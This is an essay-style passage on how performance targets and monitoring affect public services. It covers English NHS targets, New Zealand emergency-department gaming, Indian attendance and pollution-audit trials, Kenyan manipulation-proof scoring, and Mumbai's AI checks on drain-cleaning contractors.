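Three English ambulance trusts met the target in 2000–01, before trusts had star ratings, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. England overall reached 75 per cent from 2003. Wales never reached 75 per cent, and its government cut the target to 65 per cent and then 60 instead of shaming the service, which missed those targets too. Scotland stayed below 60 per cent from 2004, and Northern Ireland managed 51 per cent in 2005–06. The gap between England and the others was at least 15 percentage points, too wide for altered response-time records alone to explain.

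Within England, trusts improved mainly where their star ratings depended on it. There was no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and only one trust reached 75 per cent of them that quickly in any year from 2000–01 to 2004–05. A lesser indicator required trusts to reach those calls within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the country, and the number of trusts that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04. Some of this was intended, because the policy was meant to put the most urgent patients first. But trusts also had a reason to station ambulances in towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes, and to leave rural patients waiting longer.

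Wales spent more per person on ambulances than rural English services did, so low spending doesn't explain the Welsh results. Welsh auditors blamed inflexible shifts, old vehicles and poor management. They also reclassified a sample of 471,000 calls by the English rules and found only 0.6 per cent more in category A, so the official definitions were close enough to compare. That check couldn't account for English trusts that applied the rules in their own way.

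Bevan and Hamblin think fear of public embarrassment drove the improvement. They cite a Wisconsin experiment in which researchers published quality rankings for one group of hospitals, sent a second group its results privately and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals with public rankings did significantly more to improve than the other two groups, although they neither gained nor lost patients. If contractors react the same way, the ratings that British authorities now have to publish might influence them even when the deductions are tiny. But the English system threatened managers' jobs as well as their reputations, and the ambulance comparison can't separate the two effects. Bevan wasn't a neutral judge of the star ratings, because he had helped to develop them.

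The government said that meeting the ambulance response-time target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. Some of the supporting evidence came from Scottish patients whose hearts had stopped. Six per cent survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if ambulances had always arrived within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if they had always arrived within five. Patients don't benefit when a clerk changes a recorded response time from 8:20 to 7:58, so Bevan and Hamblin recommend also measuring how often crews get a patient's heart beating again. If recorded response times improved but that figure didn't, someone should check the times.

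### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

The ambulance comparison used averages for whole countries. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used records of individual patients who waited for planned treatment such as a hip replacement. England set a maximum wait of 18 months by March 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by December 2005. Scotland had its own limits but didn't publish each hospital's results or threaten hospital managers.

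The researchers estimated the effect of the English policy as a difference between two differences:

effect = (English wait after − English wait before) − (Scottish wait after − Scottish wait before)

Subtracting the Scottish change removes the effect of anything that altered waits equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique. The policy is estimated to have shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients did not exceed, by 55 days. The separate changes for each country, calculated from the published regression coefficients, look rather different.

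| Change from 1997–99 to 2000–04, in days | England | Scotland | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | −4 | +8 | −13 |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | −21 | +34 | −55 |

More than half of the estimated effect comes from waits getting longer in Scotland. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would probably have lengthened too without targets. This is plausible, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar course to those in Scotland. Differences in health spending, staffing and patients' needs don't seem to explain the result, because adjusting for them raised the estimates to 16 days on average and 74 days at the 90th percentile. But if Scottish hospitals had some other problem specific to them after 2000, the targets achieved less than these estimates suggest.

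Propper and colleagues also looked for the side effects that critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted about 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment than expected from the Scottish trend, without admitting fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. Waits didn't cluster just below the limit, perhaps because the limit kept falling and a wait just inside one year's limit would breach the next year's. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

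The results did support one prediction, that hospitals under more pressure to meet the target would suspend more patients and remove more from the waiting list. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for surgery, which stopped the clock, or remove them from the list altogether. The researchers calculated the share of each hospital's waiting patients who would breach the limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. For each extra percentage point in that share, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more.

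Some of these removals were surely correct, because waiting lists include people who have died or been treated elsewhere, and a hospital under pressure has good reason to remove them. The study doesn't show how many of the people removed still needed an operation, because its waiting times cover only patients who were eventually admitted. The researchers concluded that the removals probably did no harm, because death rates didn't rise, but they acknowledged that those rates also covered only treated patients.

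Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, and by 2.1 points more among heart attack patients. Something other than the waiting targets may have caused this difference, because hospitals within England that were under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates. The results are better evidence that the targets didn't increase deaths than that they reduced them.

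### Estimating waits without the four-hour target

The best-known English target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, lowered to 95 per cent in 2010. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman studied all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects others had suggested.

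It was harder to establish whether the target changed patients' chances of survival. The target applied to every hospital in England, so there was no comparison group, and there were no systematic data on waits from before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, solved this problem with a method economists had developed to study taxes. When a tax rate jumps at a certain income, people's incomes bunch just below that income, and the size of the bunch indicates how strongly they responded. The lengths of emergency visits bunch in the same way just before four hours.

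The study used records of 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed past the time limit, more than twice the average payment for an emergency visit. Software in many departments warned staff as a patient approached the limit.

The researchers counted how many visits ended in each ten-minute interval. They assumed that the target affected only stays between roughly three hours and some upper limit, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that window. The curve inside the window gave the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of how long patients would have stayed without the target. They chose the start of the window by eye and adjusted the end until the surplus of visits before four hours equalled the shortfall after, since the patients whom staff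 hurried through would otherwise have stayed past four hours. This put the end of the window at 400 minutes.

For instance, the curve might predict that 900 patients would leave during the fourth hour and 1,000 between four hours and 400 minutes. If the hospital's records show 1,300 and 600, the target caused 400 patients to leave before four hours instead of after. In the real data, the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who left before four hours because of it.

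Estimating the target's effect on deaths took a further step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the fourth hour raises the death rate there even if nobody's care has changed. Suppose the 900 patients in the example have a 2 per cent risk of dying within a month and the 400 have a 3 per cent risk. We would then expect 30 deaths (18 + 12). If only 27 patients die, the target appears to have reduced deaths by a tenth. Using this reasoning, Gruber and colleagues found that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then from all causes.

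This assumes that the hurried patients were typical of those who would have stayed longer. If staff instead picked out healthier patients, with a 2.25 per cent risk of death, the expected number of deaths in the example would be 27 and the benefit would disappear. The researchers tested the assumption on characteristics that a target can't change, such as age, and found little sign of selection. That is reassuring, but nurses could still have selected patients by how ill they looked, which the database doesn't record.

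Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Many of the extra inpatients received hardly any treatment on the ward, so hospitals seem to have admitted them mainly to end their recorded waits. The researchers attribute the lower death rate to quicker care rather than the extra admissions, partly because it fell most among the kinds of patients whose waits had changed the most. This part of the evidence isn't causal, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU.

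The method also holds staffing, computer systems and funding constant. It estimates the immediate effect of removing the deadline, which may be quite different from the policy's total effect since 2004, when hospitals began to reorganise their emergency departments around the deadline.

### Patients who left only on the computer

A cluster of visits recorded as ending just before four hours might also mean that staff entered false times. People who invent times favour certain final digits, so Gruber and colleagues checked whether all ten digits were equally common. They estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of records were false. They also pointed out that 23 per cent of hospitals had missed the target by less than two percentage points and could have avoided fines if falsifying times had been easy.

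Evidence from New Zealand suggests that this test can miss some false records. In 2009 the government told hospitals to deal with 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals, using computer records and 68 interviews. Staff at all four described "clock-stopping", which meant marking patients as gone while they were still in the department. A nurse who did this at 5 hours 52 minutes would record a time with no suspicious final digit.

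The researchers measured the spike before the deadline with a simple formula:

spike = a − (b + c) ÷ 2

The spike is the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the six-hour deadline, minus the average of the percentages who left in the 15 minutes before that and the 15 minutes after the deadline. If 10% left in the last 15 minutes, 4% in the period before and 2% in the period after, the spike is 7 percentage points. In 2009 only one of the hospitals had a noticeable spike, and it was small. By 2012 one had a spike of more than 8 points and the others had spikes of about 4.

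They also looked at stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes. About a tenth of these should be exactly 360, but at one hospital the figure was 24 per cent. False records could explain the excess, but so could staff really hurrying patients out by the deadline, because 360 minutes meets it and the other nine values miss it. The case for clock-stopping is much stronger with the interviews than with the numbers alone.

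One hospital added easy cases to its figures by counting patients whom family doctors had referred to its short-stay unit as emergency visits lasting a few minutes, although the emergency department didn't treat them. By 2012, stays of under 15 minutes made up 24 per cent of its visits, so it needed to move only 93.4 per cent of its other patients through in time to score 95 per cent overall. The practice added little to the hospital's score, which had risen from 55.5 per cent to 97.8 per cent and would still have been about 97 per cent without these very short visits.

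In New Zealand, the real improvements came in roughly the first 18 months. Gaming intensified later, after hospitals had opened short-stay units where they could move patients who were about to breach the target. Of the four hospitals, the one with the lowest final score, 84.8 per cent, was also one where staff resisted pressure to falsify times. That resistance partly explains why it would have come last in a ranking by score.

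Clock-stopping probably happened in England too, so some of the 59-minute reduction may have existed only in the records. But it can't easily explain the lower death rate, because falsely recording that a patient has left doesn't help the patient survive.

### Whether the gains justified the gaming

Critics of targets can point to the lost eyesight, the queues of ambulances and the altered response times. Defenders reply that waits had been a problem for decades and gentler methods hadn't worked. Bevan and Hamblin argue that if nobody has a reason to cheat on a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, so a government that wants results should expect gaming and build in checks from the start. England left out the checks, and they think this is why the public gave the government so little credit for improvements that were largely real.

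*Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, LSE's 2014 summary of Bevan's research, makes a narrower recommendation. Targets with sanctions can work if they measure something important accurately and are hard to manipulate. The summary gives ambulance response times as an example, which is odd given what inspectors found at a third of ambulance trusts. It gives policing as an example of a service where targets can make performance worse. It also reports that Scotland later matched England's results by making its managers more accountable for meeting targets. This is some of the best evidence that funding alone does not explain England's early lead.

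The Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* gives more of the credit to the funding and practical help that came with the targets. It blames the threat of dismissal and public shaming for gamed data, bullying and obsessive checking. England introduced the funding, the help and the threats at about the same time, so nobody can say with much confidence how well the targets would have worked without the threats.

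Targets also have less effect when hospitals can't meet them. In a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017), defenders of the four-hour target said it had undoubtedly reduced waits but acknowledged that the NHS as a whole hadn't met it since 2015. They blamed rising demand and full hospitals, and feared that abolishing the target would make a difficult winter worse. When NHS England later planned to abolish it, Black (2022) objected in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that stays much longer than four hours lead to more deaths among patients who need admission.

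That is a good reason to keep measuring long stays, but not for a cut-off at exactly four hours, which gives a hospital no reason to hurry a patient who has already passed it. Measuring the average stay, or counting each extra hour after the fourth, would give the hospital a reason to hurry those patients too.

Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make the checking less predictable, with random visits and an independent body to audit the data. They warn against relying on statistics alone, citing the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistician showed that routine monitoring of death rates could have exposed him in 1988. But that calculation used records from when Shipman didn't know he was being monitored. If he had known the threshold, he could have stayed below it. Similarly, ambulance staff who know that inspectors look for a spike at eight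 minutes can avoid one by recording late responses as various times under eight minutes, such as 7:20 and 7:45.

### The waiting list in 2026

The British government has again made waiting times a central promise, pledging to restore the NHS's 18-week standard for planned treatment by July 2029. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines whether the NHS is on track to do so. The English waiting list grew for a second month in August 2026, to 7.37 million treatments (Turner, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*, 2026).

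The size of the list has the weakness that Propper and colleagues found in the older waiting-time figures, because patients can leave it without treatment:

list at end = list at start + additions − treatments − other removals

If a trust starts a month with 50,000 people on its waiting list, adds 10,000, treats 9,000 and removes 1,500 for other reasons, the list shrinks to 49,500 even though the trust treated fewer people than it added. If it published only the total, it would seem to be catching up. Without the removals, the list would have grown to 51,000.

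Whether that is gaming depends on who the 1,500 people were. If they had died, recovered or had their operations elsewhere, the shorter list is more accurate. If they had only failed to answer a letter, many may still need treatment, and some will return with a new referral and a waiting time reset to zero. Publishing removals separately, with the reasons, would show how much they contribute to a falling list. Someone independent of the trust would have to check those reasons by telephoning a random sample of the people removed and asking whether they still needed care.

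## Field experiments with automated recording and independent checks

Researchers studying England's four-hour target had no comparison group. A randomised trial creates one by giving a new monitor to some people or sites, chosen at random, while the rest carry on as before. If both groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the monitor. Economists have run several such trials, mostly in India, and usually also measured the results separately to check how accurate the monitor's records were.

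### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, ran about 150 small village schools, each with one teacher and around 20 pupils. If the teacher stayed away, the school was closed. In August 2003, unannounced visitors found 44 per cent of the teachers absent.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, describe a trial that began the next month, with cameras in 57 randomly chosen schools and none in another 56. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera added a tamper-proof date and time. A day was valid if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers without cameras earned 1,000 rupees a month, about $23, regardless of attendance. For teachers with cameras, the formula was

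monthly pay = 500 rupees + 50 rupees × (valid days above 10)

so 20 valid days still earned 1,000 rupees, and a teacher who never came got 500.

The researchers visited every school once a month without warning. Over 30 months they found 21 per cent of teachers absent in the schools with cameras and 42 per cent in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil to about the 57th percentile. In a further round of visits in 2006–07, attendance was 72 per cent with cameras and 61 per cent without, so the gap had roughly halved.

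The researchers also used the visits to check the photographs. They had both a visit and a camera record for 1,337 days, and the two agreed 80 per cent of the time. In 13 per cent of cases, the visitor found the school open but the day didn't count, often because the photographs were taken too close together in time. In 4 per cent, the teacher was missing when the visitor came but appeared in both photographs. Teachers could therefore game the camera by leaving in the middle of the day, but few seem to have done so.

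Paying teachers for attendance did not appear to make them teach less once they were at school, a response that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of several tasks would allow. Visitors found no difference between the two groups in whether teachers were in the classroom, had used the blackboard or were talking to the pupils. These measures are crude, but the test scores also suggest that teaching did not suffer. Teachers said they prepared little for lessons, so teaching probably took little extra effort once they were at school.

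The camera and the pay formula were introduced together, but the formula helps to separate their effects. A teacher with five valid days and only five working days left in the month would earn 500 rupees whether or not he came in again that month. On the first of the next month, the count restarted and attendance could again raise his pay. Attendance jumped at the change of month among teachers in this position, but not among those who had already passed ten days. The camera was in use throughout, so the money probably explains the jump.

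### Nurses and their exempt days

Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same district. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) reports two linked trials at rural health centres. In one, the charity monitored nurses every Monday at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, with 39 centres for comparison. In the other, it monitored a second nurse three days a week at 16 centres, with 12 for comparison. Nurses had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day with a locked, password-protected machine.

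The district's chief health officer announced the penalties in February 2006. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and a nurse who did so for a second month would be suspended.

At centres with one nurse, unannounced visitors found 59 per cent of monitored nurses present on Mondays between May and October 2006, compared with 30 per cent of unmonitored nurses. The 30 per cent figure is less reliable because visits to the unmonitored centres began only in September. From November to June 2007, both groups averaged 43 per cent. Among second nurses at centres with more than one nurse, the monitored group's higher attendance lasted longer, but that difference had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

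Banerjee and colleagues used the stamped registers to help find out why. As nurses came in less, the registers showed more "exempt days", when nurses were supposedly working elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine, but no rise in absences. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she got another, and she could delay that by being out when the technician came. In September 2007, Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to hand in broken machines at an office and collect them within three days.

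Nurses could get exempt days only with the cooperation of their supervisors, who worked at larger health centres. The number of official meetings hadn't increased, but nurses reported more surveys and vaccination rounds, which were hard to check. The supervisors wouldn't share their own lists of exemptions. They may have invented reasons for nurses to be away or accepted the reasons nurses gave, but either way the penalties stopped working.

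A few exemptions were enough to do this. Suppose a nurse comes to work on four of her 12 monitored days in a month. She has missed eight days, or 67 per cent, and loses eight days' pay. If her supervisor exempts three of the missed days, her recorded absence falls to five days, or 42 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent threshold, so she loses nothing.

The nurses treated no more patients even while their attendance was higher. Visitors found, on average, fewer than one patient in an open centre. Villagers may have given up on the public system or not wanted the care it offered. For these centres, attendance was a poor measure of the service even when the register was accurate.

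### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

The southern state of Karnataka introduced fingerprint readers to record when staff at its primary health centres arrived and left. The trial covered 322 centres in five districts from 2010 to 2012, according to J-PAL's summary, *Evaluating the Karnataka Integrated Medical Information and Disease Surveillance System*. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2016), in *The devil is in the details*, found that the readers raised staff presence by 15 per cent, a proportional increase equivalent to going from 40 to 46 per cent of staff present. Junior staff improved most and doctors least.

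An earlier draft, Dhaliwal and Hanna's *Deal with the Devil* (2013), reports that babies in the monitored areas were 26 per cent less likely to weigh under 2,500 grams at birth. Birth weight depends on the months before delivery, so better antenatal care from nurses is a plausible cause. Doctors also delivered 16 per cent more babies, but some of that increase may have come from women in these areas shifting towards larger public hospitals and private ones, which had no fingerprint readers.

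The state rarely used the data to cut pay or leave. Dhaliwal and Hanna attribute this to logistical problems and to fear that staff, especially doctors, would protest or quit. The fear had some basis, since staff at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs and the centres found it harder to hire nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Dhaliwal and Hanna's working paper describes an implicit deal in which the government tolerates absence and private practice to keep staff in rural posts. If so, enforcing attendance amounts to a pay cut, and the government may have to raise salaries to compensate.

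Karnataka ended the programme because it had not improved doctors' attendance, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*. The personnel management news site HRKatha reports that a minister later ordered biometric attendance at more than 3,000 hospitals and offices in April 2022, and that staff had to record their attendance and location by phone from August 2024. Medical Dialogues' *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance* describes another system that flags any doctor who leaves the hospital grounds without permission. These devices may be harder to fool, but managers still have little reason to punish doctors they can't replace.

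### Who controlled the exceptions

All three schemes produced usable attendance records, but they differed in who decided the consequences of an absence. The charity Seva Mandir employed the teachers, checked the photographs and paid by formula. It was so strict that teachers complained about losing a day's credit after staying for four hours and 55 minutes. If a camera broke, the teacher had 48 hours to call a hotline, and the charity sent someone to replace it. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, points out that the charity had more control over its schools than a government usually has over its own.

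In the nurses' scheme, the charity kept the register, but health officials approved the exemptions and paid the salaries. The nurses pressed these officials to drop the scheme. Cancelling it would have been embarrassing, while granting exemptions satisfied the nurses and kept the paperwork in order. The chief health officer received graphs of the rising exemptions, so better information alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In Karnataka, nobody needed to invent exemptions because the government seldom imposed the penalties.

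J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over them. The three trials can't prove this general rule, because they differed in other ways too. The teachers were on short contracts, with many applicants for their jobs, while rural doctors were scarce. However, job security can't explain everything, because the second nurses in Rajasthan also had yearly contracts and their improvement still disappeared.

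The scheme needed some exemptions to be fair, because nurses do go out to vaccinate children. A better safeguard than removing them would be to have someone other than the supervisor check a random sample, for instance by asking villagers whether the vaccination round took place. Outsourced services need the same check, because an operator's staff can also invent excuses, as Serco's did in Cornwall.

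### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An authority that distrusts an operator's reports can require an outside audit, but the auditor may depend on the operator for work. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Because each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, a lenient auditor can expect more business. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

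Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 received an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.

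In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could offset understating another.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of readings for particulates, the fine particles in chimney gases, as within the legal limit. They reported 73 per cent as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that band and 59 per cent were above the limit. This ruled out the honest explanation for the cluster, that plants cleaned their emissions just enough to comply.

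Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system put the share of readings within the limits 29 percentage points higher than the back-checks did. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

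Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after the researchers had recently back-checked one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a check mattered in itself. But if factories still chose their auditors, the auditors would have a reason to please them despite back-checks, and if no one back-checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee and be no more accurate.

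### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

The auditors' reports couldn't show whether pollution had fallen, because the reform also changed how auditors reported it. Reported compliance was 15 percentage points lower at the reformed plants, so an official who looked only at the reports would have thought these plants were dirtier. This possibility appears in the worked example of checking, where the score falls as the real service improves.

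About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

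The reform raised the share of readings within the legal limits by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Emissions fell mainly among the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found emissions less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found emissions more than ten times the limit.

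The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 35 percentage points for air pollutants and 17 for water pollutants, but more honest reporting didn't always lead to cleaner plants. The final measurements showed a sizeable fall only in water pollution, and that estimate was imprecise.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on new equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative because they depend on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution did.

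### A manipulation-proof score in Kenya

The Indian trials tested ways to make records more accurate. Another approach, proposed in the theory of strategic classification, is to design a score that accounts for gaming in advance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this with 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya assess applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that paid people according to characteristics it predicted from their phone use. One weekly offer was for up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the user had a high income.

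The researchers first had to learn how hard each behaviour was to change. They surveyed participants to learn their real incomes and recorded their phone use in weeks when it didn't affect their pay. In other weeks, they offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as three shillings for every text sent. Each extra US cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5.

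They summarised these responses as a cost for each behaviour, which measures how quickly further changes become expensive. In the version of the model they used, someone who knows the scoring rule will respond as follows:

change in behaviour = points for each unit of the behaviour ÷ cost of changing it

A standard machine-learning rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every outgoing text, because high earners sent fewer. With an estimated manipulation cost of 0.035, the formula predicts about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The manipulation-proof rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the predicted drop was about three texts a week. Outgoing calls were harder to manipulate, and the manipulation-proof rule kept most of the weight the standard rule gave them.

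The computer chose these weights by minimising the average of

(true value − score after people have changed their behaviour)²

A standard method uses the score from before anyone changed their behaviour. If everyone cut the same number of texts, the rule could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. But some people are better at gaming than others. In the Kenyan data, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so gaming could put a skilled manipulator ahead of a genuine high earner.

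Björkegren and colleagues then randomly assigned people to one of the two rules. They either kept the rule hidden or showed people its weights, with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. They used rules for income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The table gives the typical error for all three together, in dollars of weekly payment.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
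| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Manipulation-proof | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent, but replacing the hidden standard rule with a disclosed manipulation-proof one increased error by only 8 per cent. An authority that knows which measures are easy to fake might therefore lose less accuracy than it fears by publishing its criteria.

When the rule was hidden, people often guessed wrong. Those trying to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule moved in the right direction on average, but responses varied so much that neither pattern is statistically clear. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses these erratic responses to argue against models that assume everyone games a rule perfectly.

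Phone use also predicted some of the traits poorly. The income rule explained about 2 per cent of the variation in income, and the intelligence rule less than half a per cent, while the activity rule explained 62 per cent. The comparison of disclosed rules for income used only 165 weekly observations. The experiment is decent evidence that allowing for manipulation helps, but the size of the benefit could be very different in another setting.

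Few authorities could run an experiment like this on their operators. As a cheaper method, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The difficulty of gaming implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although they expected gaming to be easier than it was. An authority could ask former site supervisors which of its KPIs are easiest to fake before deciding how much weight to give each.

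### Applying the results to service companies

Gujarat's plants resemble outsourced operators more than teachers or phone users do, because they are businesses with something to hide from an authority. But they were small and medium-sized, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. If penalties are as small as the deductions at English PFI hospitals, back-checks might make reports accurate without improving the service.

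Auditor independence may also be harder to arrange for a hospital contract. In Gujarat, 34 auditing firms worked in the trial's second year, measuring pollutants by standard methods. Fewer firms may know how to inspect a specialised hospital building. A back-check ten days later would reveal little about whether a ward was clean on the day of the first inspection, so the second inspector would have to arrive within hours. The inspector's fee shouldn't rise with the deductions, since that would replace a bias towards the operator with one towards the authority.

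Companies also have longer to learn how the scoring works. The Kenyan participants used the app for about 16 weeks and typically earned around $3 a week from these offers, so few had much reason to study the scoring rule. A cleaning company with hundreds of sites could compare its scores for years. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Chile in which fish sellers facing stricter enforcement of a ban learned how the inspections worked and became better at evading them. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and its researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

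A trial on service companies would also need a different design. Suppose a council randomly chose 20 of the 40 schools in a cleaning contract for back-checks. The contractor could move its best cleaners to those schools, which would then look better partly because the other 20 had got worse. Randomly choosing whole contracts for back-checks would reduce this problem if each had a different operator. Several dozen hospital trusts could run such a trial together, though one council couldn't run it alone.

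## Observation of AI systems that check contractors' work

Since March 2025, Mumbai has used an AI system to check whether its drain-cleaning contractors have done the work they bill for. The city introduced it everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group. Nearly all the figures come from the city, which keeps the money whenever the system rejects a claim. The case is still useful because the contractors are companies working under ordinary contracts, they supply much of the footage the system checks, and officials have described in some detail how contractors tried to fool it.

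Every year before the monsoon, contractors dig silt out of Mumbai's drains and the Mithi river so that rainwater can reach the sea. ThePrint's *How Mumbai civic body is using AI to hold contractors accountable* reports that about 25 companies held two-year contracts worth more than Rs 450 crore in total. (A crore is ten million rupees, or about $115,000 in 2025.) The city aims to finish 80 per cent of each year's cleaning by the end of May. After that, rain washes in new silt, which makes it hard to tell how much a contractor removed.

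### How the city checks a lorryload of silt

The contracts require photographs and video before, during and after the work. According to the Free Press Journal's *Mumbai News*, each upload must carry the date, time and coordinates. Contractors must film 30 seconds of every job, and the whole length of each small drain before and after cleaning it. The city's engineers must also be on site.

When a loaded lorry reaches the weighing machine, the system reads its number plate, matches it to a contractor and records the time. It then checks images of the lorry for silt, and rejects any image in which a tarpaulin covers the load. The city has also drawn boundaries around its drains on a digital map (geofencing), so that software can check whether footage came from the right place.

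*BMC Saves ₹15 Crore Using AI To Monitor Stormwater Drain Desilting* (Bhujbal, 2026) reports that the city treats a trip as incomplete and doesn't pay for it if the footage is missing or the AI doesn't verify it. The platform cost about Rs 25 lakh (2.5 million rupees), roughly a fiftieth of what the city withheld from contractors in the first few months.

In November 2025, the Brihanmumbai Municipal Corporation, Mumbai's city government, published a document that makes the system look less complete. The *Expression of Interest for Study, Development, Implementation, and Maintenance of AI/ML-enabled solutions* invited technology companies to propose improvements, including a link between weighing data and number plates, which ThePrint had described as already working. The corporation also wanted a geofence around the dumping ground because its GPS tracking didn't show exactly where lorries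 unloaded. Staff still measured the depth of silt by hand. According to Bhujbal, the dumping grounds had geotags by April 2026, so the city may have fixed at least one of these problems before the second season.

Much of what officials call AI could be a fixed rule, since a computer needs no training to detect a missing file or a lorry outside a boundary. Recognising silt or a fake video calls for a trained model, and the city has said little about how well its system does this. Abhijit Bangar, the official in charge, said in the first season that the system wasn't 100 per cent accurate at identifying fake images. In 2026 he expected "80 to 90% of efficacy", but didn't explain what the percentage measured.

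Even 90 per cent accuracy could cause many false rejections. Suppose contractors claim 48,000 trips, about as many as the city recorded by October 2025, and 5 per cent are fake. A model that correctly classifies 90 per cent of both fake and real trips would reject 2,160 of the 2,400 fakes. It would also reject 4,560 of the 45,600 real trips, so about two thirds of the rejected trips would be real.

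The actual rate of false rejections was probably lower, since contractors hadn't objected to losing pay over fake footage, according to Bangar. But they may have kept quiet to protect their chances of future work. The Mainstream's *BMC Uses AI to Recover ₹13 Crore by Detecting Desilting Irregularities* (2025) reports that the city made deductions immediately, without asking contractors for an explanation. An appeal process, or a human review of randomly chosen rejections, would have shown how often the system was wrong.

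### Videos from the office and from a second phone

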